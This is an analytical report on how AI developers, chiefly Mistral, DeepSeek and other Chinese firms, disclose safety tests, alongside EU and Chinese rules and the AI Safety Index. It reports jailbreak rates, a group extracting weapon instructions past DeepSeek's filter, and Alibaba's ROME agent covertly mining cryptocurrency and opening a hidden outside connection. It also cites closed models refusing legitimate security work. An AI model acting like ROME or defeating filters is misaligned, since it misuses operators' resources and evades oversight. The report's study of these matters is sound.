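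Mistral may know much more than it has published. During the preview, it said it was red-teaming the model with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities, who would use a version with less moderation and stronger cyber abilities. This is a sensible way to test an open-weight model because it comes closer to what an attacker could do with the weights. But training continued for three weeks after the preview, so unless Mistral kept giving the testers newer versions, they examined a different model from the one it released.

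### The missing framework and Mistral's defence

Mistral still had not published the framework it promised at Seoul when METR counted published frameworks in December 2025. There is no sign that it has published one since.

Mistral justifies releasing Large 4 openly by citing the needs of defenders. It argues that a provider's refusals can block legitimate security research, that a company faces a new danger if it loses access to a model during an attack, and that attackers already get around the safeguards on closed models. An organisation that runs Large 4 on its own computers can set its own rules, and no provider can cut off its access.

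These advantages matter because a security team often has to prove that a flaw exists before anyone will fix it, and the near-zero scores of Astra and Claude show how often closed models refuse that work. But attackers can also set their own rules. To judge whether defenders gain more than attackers, readers would need to know how much of an attack Large 4 can carry out by itself, which a test of finding and repairing flaws doesn't measure.

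According to ITPro, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told journalists at the launch that Large 4 was ahead of Chinese models in some respects, including cyber. He said this disproved the idea that Europe cannot compete.

### What the European code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission (2025) says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

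Signing the code is voluntary. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company which follows the code complies with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in another way. CSET (2025) also lists the four risks that signatories must always assess, which are the same four that xAI adopted in its June 2026 framework.

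The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. A signatory must write a framework with measurable levels of risk, and then a Model Report for each model it places on the market. The Model Report requirements resemble STREAM's but cover more kinds of risk. The company must justify releasing the model and say what would invalidate that justification. It must also explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's full ability, and how the results compare with human baselines, where these exist. Smaller companies may give less detail.

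Two provisions matter especially for open-weight models. The chapter lists a model's release strategy and how easily others can remove its safeguards as possible sources of risk. Its definition of a model also includes versions with few or no safeguards. A company therefore couldn't meet the chapter's requirements by reporting only that its finished model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests.

The Model Report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but the public is entitled to much less information.

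| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the company must publish, if a summary is required |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results relevant to serious risks, with the methods | A high-level description of the risk assessment |
| Examples of the model's answers | At least five random samples from each relevant test, and more on request | No specific requirement |
| Safeguards | A description of each safeguard and its limitations | A high-level description, without sensitive details |
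| Reasons for release | A detailed justification, including safety margins | No specific requirement |

The company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish anything about a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish its framework either. According to CSET, companies need to publish only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the European market.

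This exemption has the same weakness that McCaslin and colleagues found in comparisons with rivals. The company also initially judges whether publication is necessary.

### Who signed, and whether the chapter covers Mistral

CSET reported in July 2025 that Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supported the code and that Meta would not sign it. By August, all four supporters had signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the Chinese developers compared here was among the first signatories.

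Whether a company signed the code of practice has not reliably predicted what it publishes. Meta refused to sign but later published more than 150 pages on Muse Spark. Mistral signed, and its announcements of Large 4 contain one refusal rate and a set of cyber scores.

The chapter applies to Mistral's models only if they are advanced enough. The AI Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Meta's 2026 framework. Stanford CRFM found that Mistral had not disclosed how much computing it used for Medium 3, so outsiders can't check whether that model passed the threshold.

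Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, which allows a rough estimate of the training compute. If each chip carried out about 10^15 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for this hardware, the cluster would pass the threshold in about a month. Training a flagship model usually takes longer, so the presumption probably applies.

Mistral could still contest the presumption. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting wrote that they had expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold. They urged the Commission to give developers a quick way to challenge the presumption. Mistral could point out that at least five Chinese open-weight models outscored the Large 4 preview on Artificial Analysis's general index. Its claim to have one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity would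 weaken that argument.

### What the regulator sees and the public does not

If the chapter covers Large 4, Mistral's duties began before the preview. A company must notify the Commission about such a model, then finalise its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. The Model Report is due by the time the model reaches the market. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 working days if the company supplies an interim report with its reasons for release. For a model launched on 6 October, the full delay would have moved the deadline to 27 October.

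Mistral might then have needed to update the report before releasing the weights two days later. The chapter requires an update before release if a deliberate change, such as further training, materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable. Three weeks of extra training and a switch from a hosted service to downloadable weights could well meet that test.

Mistral could have done all of this without publishing any of it. It could have tested whether Large 4 could help with biological weapons, sent the AI Office every result, and judged that the public did not need a summary. It could also have given the office a complete safety framework, which would have satisfied the code but not Mistral's promise at Seoul to publish one.

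There is a reasonable argument for sending the details to a regulator. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, and it can ask for more samples of a model's answers. No developer gives the public that kind of access. A company may also be more candid about a bad result if its competitors won't read it.

But the arrangement depends on the regulator having enough skilled people to check what it receives. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and said that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. Confidential reports also don't help the people who download Large 4. Mistral tells them to run the model under their own policies, and they would need Mistral's test results to set them.

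The Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, two months before the preview of Large 4. It could have asked Mistral for a Model Report without the public knowing, because the AI Office must keep what companies submit confidential. Even if there is no public case against a developer, the office may have requested documents from it and may have been dissatisfied with what it received.

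## What Chinese developers publish and what Chinese rules ask of them

Chinese developers have duties to a regulator, as Mistral does, but the tests that Chinese regulators require mostly concern what a model says, rather than whether it could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. The developers' papers explain model design and training at length. Any safety results they publish mostly show how often a model refuses requests. DeepSeek has published an unusually full set of safety results for one model, but only eight months after releasing it.

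### DeepSeek-R1 at launch and in *Nature*

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. In the launch paper, DeepSeek explained how it had trained R1 to reason and reported how well the model did at mathematics and programming, but included no section on safety results. It mentioned safety training mainly as a drawback. R1 scored 63.7% on a set of factual questions in Chinese, compared with 68.0% for its predecessor, V3, and DeepSeek attributed the drop to R1's tendency to refuse some questions after safety training.

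DeepSeek released R1's safety results with the peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published on 17 September. This version added an ethics statement, and according to *Nature*'s news coverage, the team added detail on safety after comments from reviewers. The full safety report is in the supplement and in DeepSeek's own revised edition of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Some of the figures come from a public leaderboard as it stood in April 2025, three months after the model's launch.

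In the ethics statement, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to obtain dangerous content such as plans for making explosives. They add that R1's stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that anyone can retrain a public model and weaken its protections. The point about reasoning is a claim about dangerous capability that an uplift study or a review of the plans by explosives experts could test, but the safety report contains neither.

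DeepSeek measured R1's scientific knowledge, but only as a sign of reasoning ability. R1 scored 71.5% on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, lower than people with doctorates scored when they could use the web. DeepSeek expected that giving R1 web access would narrow or close the gap. It did not link the score to a threat model or set a threshold for it.

### What R1's safety tests found

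The safety report covers refusals, bias and jailbreaks. For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions. The subjects range from discrimination and family ethics to terrorism and cybercrime. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its verdicts matched human judgments in more than 95% of the cases DeepSeek checked. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreak prompts drawn at random from a collection of 2,232.

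It tested R1 and V3 both alone and with the filter that it runs on its own chat service.

| System | Unsafe answers to direct questions (%) | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
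| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

The first row matters most for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter. That version gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time under jailbreaks. Comparing it with closed models is a little unfair, since their figures include whatever filters their developers run. But V3 on its own, also open-weight, did far better than R1.

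DeepSeek could have left that number out, and publishing it helps anyone thinking of building on R1. However, its summary is more favourable than its data. DeepSeek describes the safety of the model by itself as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is fair for direct questions but not for jailbreaks. It also says that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions with the filter and to 28.9% without it, which was the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

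There is a similar problem with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. R1 alone gave safe responses to only 35.0% of them. The score rose to 58.0% when R1's written-out reasoning was left out of the judging, so some of the harmful material was in the reasoning. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. But only 100 of HarmBench's 400 text-only requests concern copyright. If DeepSeek used all 400, copyright can explain at most 25 of the 65 points that R1 lost. DeepSeek gives no separate results for HarmBench's requests about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, so even R1's refusal rate on weapons requests is unknown.

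DeepSeek also tested the models in 50 languages, with 9,330 questions. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points without the filter and 85.9% with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned 88.3%. A model that refused every question would have earned 80%, so the scores don't clearly show how well the models answered.

### The filter on DeepSeek's own service

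DeepSeek's good results depend on the filter. A program compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the whole exchange to V3 with instructions to check the answer against eleven safety standards, and the service can then withdraw the exchange.

One of DeepSeek's safety standards bans advice on making weapons and controlled biochemicals, along with advice on gambling, drugs, hacking and fraud. Others ban vulgar language, predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes, and false promises to make phone calls for the user. Another requires answers to follow local policies and laws. DeepSeek published these instructions in full and recommended that other companies running R1 build something similar. Meta, by contrast, withheld the details of its systems for detecting misuse.

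The filter cut the share of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts from 85.9% to 4.3%, which is lower than the share for direct questions. This may be because the jailbreak templates are easy to spot. Like Meta's attacks on Muse Spark, the templates are fixed, so an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal could succeed more often.

Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* gives some support to that worry. The China Media Project, a research group, used English-language jailbreaks on DeepSeek's website, where the filter was presumably running. The group says it easily obtained accurate instructions for producing anthrax, cyanide, fentanyl and several explosives. This suggests that 4.3% is too low for people who set out to defeat the filter. But the group doesn't explain how it checked the instructions or how many attempts it made, so the result doesn't show that R1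 could help anyone succeed.

Lingua Sinica also complains that DeepSeek buried its jailbreak results in a technical paper, and says R1's jailbreak rate was up to three times that of comparable models. That is about right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, but R1's rate was seven times o1's.

### DeepSeek's later models

Peer review seems to have led DeepSeek to publish one safety report, but not to report safety tests regularly. DeepSeek published its V3.2 paper in December 2025, less than three months after the *Nature* article, and appears to have included no comparable tests.

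*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two open-weight models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. The paper has sections on attention, training software, standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none on safety. DeepSeek does not mention misuse or loss of control in its closing discussion of limitations and future work.

The paper shows that DeepSeek can run careful tests with people. DeepSeek built 30 office-work tasks covering 13 industries and had people compare V4's results with Claude Opus 4.6's without knowing which model had produced which. It also compared V4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on everyday Chinese writing, where V4 won 62.7% of the time. A study of whether V4 helps a novice plan an attack would need different experts and much stricter security, but similar organisation.

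One of DeepSeek's tests comes close to a test of dangerous capability, although DeepSeek does not present it that way. DeepSeek collected about 200 programming tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30. The tasks include building features, fixing bugs and diagnosing faults, some in software for training AI models. V4-Pro completed 67% of them, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. 52% said yes and 39% leaned towards yes, though they complained of trivial mistakes and misread instructions.

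Like xAI, DeepSeek reports these results only as a sign of usefulness, but they are some of the better public evidence of how much a Chinese model can speed up its own developer's work.

*DeepSeek-V4* also gives good reason to test the model more thoroughly. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro, in its strongest setting, trails the best models in reasoning by about three to six months, and reports that it beats GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2, as "High" in biology and chemistry. Reasoning benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, and V4 may know less virology than its scores suggest, but a company that believes it has matched a model with that rating has good reason to check.

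### Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax

Alibaba published less on safety for Qwen3 than for Qwen2. The Qwen2 paper, from July 2024, included a short test in several languages for harmful answers about illegal acts, fraud, pornography and privacy. The Qwen3 paper, from May 2025, appears to have no equivalent. In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a separate model that screens requests and answers, much like Meta's Llama Guard. It classifies each one as safe, unsafe or controversial.

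Alibaba's most important disclosure concerns a model's behaviour in training. At the end of 2025, its researchers described training ROME, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Alibaba's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers traced it to the model. Without being told to do either, ROME had used some of its processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a concealed connection to an outside computer.

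This was an accident rather than a test, so it does not show how often ROME misbehaves or the limits of what it could do. ROME is also not one of the main Qwen models. But the event is more concrete than most results on loss of control, because the model acted on real servers and not in a scenario designed by testers. The researchers chose to report it in a paper about training methods, and described how they wrote new training examples to discourage such behaviour. At the time, few companies anywhere had reported anything similar.

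Z.ai's August 2025 paper on GLM-4.5 includes results on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as ethics, offensiveness, privacy and physical health. The test measures whether a model can pick out the safe option, so a perfect score doesn't rule out that the model could explain how to make a nerve agent.

In February 2026, Z.ai and Tsinghua University published *GLM-5*, which introduces the model with results in coding, reasoning and long tasks, and describes it as comparable on average to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one test, GLM-5 ran a vending machine business for a simulated year and finished with $4,432, the best result among open models. The ability to work independently for that long also matters for the risk of losing control of AI, but Z.ai presents it as a commercial strength. None of the results it highlights in the introduction concerns misuse.

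Z.ai has been more forthcoming when asked directly. It answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, which is unusual for a Chinese developer. Such answers are useful evidence about a company's procedures and intentions, but weaker evidence about a model, because outsiders can't check them against published scores.

Moonshot did better than most at launch. Its paper on Kimi K2, published within weeks of the model's release in July 2025, reports automated red-teaming that was not prompted by journal reviewers. Moonshot used public software to generate attacks on K2 and several rival models, and reported how often each model resisted. The attacks covered chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and malicious code, and some adapted over several turns. This was only a refusal test, but it was closer to severe risks than anything in R1's safety report.

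According to Mint, Moonshot began a review after researchers got its later Kimi agent models to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Mint doesn't report any findings from the review. If Moonshot publishes them, they could be the first detailed account by a Chinese developer of how it handled a specific weapons-related failure.

MiniMax joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, but METR's count of published frameworks includes no Chinese company.

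### Evidence that DeepSeek tests more than it publishes

In September 2025, the *South China Morning Post* reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for "frontier risks", including whether they could copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. The newspaper relied on one unnamed person and gave no results.

This is weak evidence about DeepSeek's models, but better evidence that the company may run such tests. The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, a competitor, so it had no obvious commercial reason to flatter DeepSeek, although its source may have had one. The claim is also plausible because DeepSeek's researchers had clearly thought about the problem. They wrote in *Nature* that better reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable.

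Mint reports that DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, and uses safety data in training to improve its models' behaviour. A company's on-record statement carries more weight than an anonymous remark, since others can hold the company to it. But the tests of bias, refusals and jailbreaks that DeepSeek ran on R1 would fit this very broad description, so the statement adds little evidence that the company tests for dangerous capabilities.

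DeepSeek also advises people who build agents with its models to restrict the agents' permissions, isolate complex tasks and require human approval for significant operations. This is sound advice, but it relies on the person running the model wanting to prevent harm.

If the *South China Morning Post*'s source is right, DeepSeek has run tests for frontier risks. More than a year after the newspaper's report, no scores from those tests appear to be public. DeepSeek would then be in the same position as xAI before it published its scores for Grok 4.

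### The tests that Chinese regulators require

China regulates chatbots more strictly than the United States does, and compliance is mandatory. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion. This requirement covers nearly every chatbot open to the Chinese public. The company must also take steps to keep children from relying too heavily on the service or becoming addicted to it.

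In February 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a technical document setting out what the assessment should involve. It sets pass marks and lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

| What the company tests | What the model must do |
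|---|---|
| Its answers to a sample from at least 2,000 questions | Give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time |
| Questions that it should refuse | Refuse at least 95% |
| Questions that it should answer | Refuse no more than 5% |

A national standard with much the same approach replaced this document in November 2025.

The limit on refusals of ordinary questions is sensible because it stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The other refusal limit is close to xAI's old 5% limit and has the same weakness, since a company can meet it with a good filter alone. xAI's questions were at least about biological and chemical weapons, which have no separate entry in the Chinese list.

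These rules help explain what DeepSeek's safety report covers. The company's in-house questions cover discrimination, crime, harm and ethics, and its filter checks answers against local policies and laws. A company that must pass a content test before it can open a service will naturally hire staff and build question sets and filters for that test, but this work doesn't show whether its model could help someone grow a virus.

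The rules also apply to the service rather than the model. They cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public. Someone abroad can download DeepSeek's or Alibaba's weights and run them privately without the filter that the regulator approved. An attacker therefore has the least reason to use the most heavily regulated version of an open-weight model.

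Little information about the assessments is public. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not their test results. As with the European code, a developer may have told its government much more than it has told anyone else. Unlike a complete European report, however, a complete Chinese filing can omit tests for weapons and loss-of-control risks.

This may explain why observers disagree so sharply about Chinese regulation. An opinion article in *Nature* argued that China leads the world in AI governance, and a scientist had called DeepSeek the most regulated AI company in the world. Lingua Sinica replied that its staff had got a recipe for anthrax from one of the most closely watched models in the world. Both sides could be right, because the state watches models closely for things other than anthrax recipes.

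### National frameworks and guidelines

China's official guidance does cover severe risks. The committee that wrote the technical document also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, from September 2024, warned that future systems might gather resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. It also warned of criminals using AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A second version followed in September 2025. The September 2026 version also names loss of control as a risk, but it creates no binding duties that depend on what a model can do.

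The framework's list of dangers gives a developer much of what it needs for a threat model. The developer could choose a test for each danger and set a threshold, but the framework doesn't require it to do so or to publish anything. The filing requirements would be the same for a model that had just surpassed expert virologists as for one that knew no virology.

Chinese guidelines issued in 2026 cover AI agents, which Mint describes as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act. Mint says the guidelines include "safety and controllability" among their basic principles. This brings Chinese policy closer to American companies' concerns about autonomy. But Mint sees a difference in emphasis, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic ask what happens if a model pursues its own goals or resists shutdown, while Chinese regulation concentrates on control, security and compliance.

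ROME's behaviour shows why the two approaches may converge. A model that opens a concealed connection from a company's servers is both a loss-of-control problem and an ordinary security breach, so even a regulator concerned only with compliance would want to know about it.

### The safety commitments of December 2024

The closest Chinese counterpart to the Seoul promise is the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, announced them. Singer found them very similar to the Seoul text, with identical language in places, and thought Seoul had probably inspired them directly. In his view, China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic version in its own political terms.

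According to Singer, companies in both groups promised to:

- use red-teaming to identify severe threats
- be open about what their most advanced models can and cannot do
- set up internal structures to keep those models secure

Both texts also call for more research into the risks of large models. Singer notes meaningful differences in scope. His list of shared promises does not include the strictest parts of the Seoul text, which are the thresholds for intolerable risk and the promise not to deploy a model above them. A promise to red-team is also easier to keep than a promise to publish a framework by a fixed date, because outsiders can't see whether a company has broken the promise to red-team.

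DeepSeek released R1 the following month without safety results. The text was then only weeks old, and R1 must have been almost finished when DeepSeek signed, so that launch is a poor test of the company's good faith. V4 is a fairer test because by then DeepSeek had had more than a year to prepare, had already written one safety report, and believed its model was close to the best in the world. It was open about V4's abilities in mathematics, writing and code, and about weaknesses such as poor slide design. On a narrow reading, that satisfies the promise to be open about capabilities and limitations, but DeepSeek left out the severe threats that the signatories had also promised to look for.

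Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit, as a step toward a shared international standard. But Z.ai had signed them and, according to METR, published no framework, so more signatures might have changed little.

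## Counts and rankings of what developers disclose

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported finding a published safety result for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers. The count covers 2021 to 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* lists the developers as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

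| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result tied to the model | 31 | 3.6 |
| A result available at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1 |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9 |
| Releases left over | 13 | 1.5 |

SemiAnalysis also concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is more relevant to severe risks than the 3.6% figure, which includes many other kinds of test.

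### What counted as a disclosure

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models. They recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results. A result had to be a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model, and could concern harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A developer's general claim that it had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it did not count.

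This rule is strict about vague claims but covers a wide range of subjects. A toxicity score counts as much as a biology test, and a one-sentence conclusion that a model poses no significant risk might count just as much. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 would presumably qualify, though not as a disclosure at launch.

News reports of the count do not explain the remaining 13 releases. Developers may have made only general safety claims about these models, which would be a limited form of disclosure but not a result.

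A developer's share also depends on how many models it has in the count. SemiAnalysis counted each size and version separately and did not extend a main model's results to the others. A developer that releases a model in eight sizes and tests only the largest would therefore score 12.5%, however good the test, while one that releases a single model with a toxicity score would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their shares because they name and divide their models differently.

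Counting every version makes sense for refusal tests, since a smaller model may refuse less reliably than a larger one. It makes less sense for dangerous capabilities, because if the largest model in a family can't help with a weapon, the smaller ones probably can't either. One good test of the largest could therefore cover them all.

The share of flagship models with a safety result would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from the reported totals. If, hypothetically, one in ten of the 857 releases were a flagship, there would be about 86 flagships. If all 31 results also belonged to different flagships, 36% of flagships would have one, ten times the published share, but only about 10% would have had one by launch. Even on these generous assumptions, most flagships would have launched without a safety result.

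The share is also lower because the count goes back to models from 2021 and 2022, before Meta had published even its one sentence on weapons tests of Llama 2. Figures for each year would show whether Chinese developers have improved.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, and counting every small, specialised or experimental model would lower their shares too. The 3.6% figure therefore can't show how far behind Chinese developers are. Comparing the documents for each company's best model is a better test.

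The count also doesn't measure how much testing took place, as Baptista points out in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. It could not include some tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes one such test, run in July 2025 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank that announced the Chinese safety commitments. The test covered 15 models: nine Qwen models, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. The academy rated nine of the 15 as medium risk but kept most of its reported results anonymous, so someone choosing between those models still couldn't tell which were riskier.

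### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute publishes an index that compares Chinese, American and European developers. The first edition came out in November 2024, and others followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The latest, *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents and sent each company a questionnaire, then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, most of them academics, who graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew.

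The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades to get an overall grade. Experts judge companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, but they decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The table gives the overall grades from the last two editions and the 2026 grades for the three areas closest to dangerous-capability reporting.

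| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 (score) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
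| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The risk-assessment column, the most relevant here, covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift studies, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. xAI ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba in this column, although both rank above it overall. An F for current harms lowers xAI's overall grade. In that category, reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children. Those reports are serious, but they are not evidence of how well xAI tests for weapons risks.

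Small differences in the overall scores mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The index lists the company's grade as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Another 0.05 points would have lifted xAI above an F.

### The evidence behind the risk grades

The next table compares what each company had published about one leading model by the institute's deadline of 3 June 2026. It uses the institute's evidence on capability tests and elicitation, and adds Meta's outside testers from the Muse Spark report. "Warning level" refers to the alerts that Google DeepMind sets below its main thresholds.

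| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Loss of control | Elicitation | Outside testers of dangerous capabilities or deception | Final tests on the released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong safeguards required | Results, no threshold | Below threshold | Results, risk judged very low | Long reasoning, tools, copies without refusal training | UK AI Security Institute | Yes |
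| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High | High | Below High | Results, no threshold | Repeated attempts, tools, copies that refuse less | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, British and US government institutes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below warning level | Warning level reached | Below warning level | Below warning level | Long reasoning, tools, questioning over several turns | Yes, unnamed | No, but it described the later changes |
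| Meta, Muse Spark | High before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Repeated attempts, tools, copies that refuse less | Irregular, Apollo Research | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Scores, no rating | Scores, no rating | None | Tests of lying and flattery | Safeguards removed | None listed | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | One score, not presented as a risk | None | None | None | None listed | Yes, but no test details |
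| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None | None | None | None | None listed | Not stated |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | None | None | None | None listed | Not stated |
| Mistral, Large 3 | None | None | None | None | None | None listed | Not stated |

Each company sets its own thresholds, so ratings in different rows are not equivalent. For example, OpenAI's "High" and Meta's "high" are based on different tests and definitions. The table shows which subjects each company reported on and how far it interpreted the results, but not which model is most dangerous.

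The leaders' documents differ in both what they measure and how much they reveal. For biology, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to use Claude Opus 4.7 for weapons work. They found it good at combining published research but weak at new approaches and prone to overconfidence. OpenAI relied more on test scores that it could compare with those of experts. One of its tests has 156 questions about 52 laboratory procedures and a baseline from 12 people with doctorates.

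The usual cybersecurity tests no longer separate the leading models, so developers have turned to harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a set of 35 Cybench challenges at the first attempt, and Anthropic wrote that the latest models had solved nearly all such challenges. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against widely used, well-protected software and rated it below "Critical", OpenAI's top level, because the model couldn't produce a complete working attack by itself.

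The evidence on AI research is less objective. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on obstacles from its own work, including 41 bugs in research experiments. Google DeepMind used a public set of seven research tasks but left out two that needed internet access. Anthropic relied partly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework, who considered how staff used the model and whether it could replace senior researchers. This kind of judgment may be more realistic than a benchmark, but outsiders can't repeat it.

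None of the nine companies reported an uplift study on its model in the table. Anthropic had run one for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, and an earlier laboratory trial with novices had included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since GPT-5. The leaders publish far more than the others, but they too lack direct evidence of how much their newest models help people, which is one reason none of them got more than a C+.

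Outside testing has limits too. The institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, which may affect the testers' independence. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished only after the company had used the model widely internally for a time, so their findings could inform the public release but came too late to prevent any problems during that internal use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to internal use.

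The table records whether the final tests used the released version, but not when the results became public. SemiAnalysis recorded publication dates but accepted much weaker evidence of testing. Readers need both facts, because a good report published months after launch doesn't help them decide whether to use the model at launch.

### Where the grades and the evidence differ

Meta's grade is the hardest to explain. Its report on Muse Spark covers every subject in the table, along with elicitation and outside testing, but Meta got a D+ for risk assessment, a full grade below the leaders. Reviewers credited Meta with more tests than before but noted that it had not tested for manipulation, such as an attempt to change someone's political beliefs. The evidence sheet contains no manipulation test for OpenAI either, yet two reviewers considered OpenAI's coverage of risks the broadest.

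Other evidence could justify the difference. The area includes independent review, and reviewers may have given Meta less credit because it had only just started publishing detailed reports. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential and sets no weights, so readers can't tell whether these factors explain the difference. With STREAM, by contrast, two people who disagree about a score can at least identify the criterion at issue.

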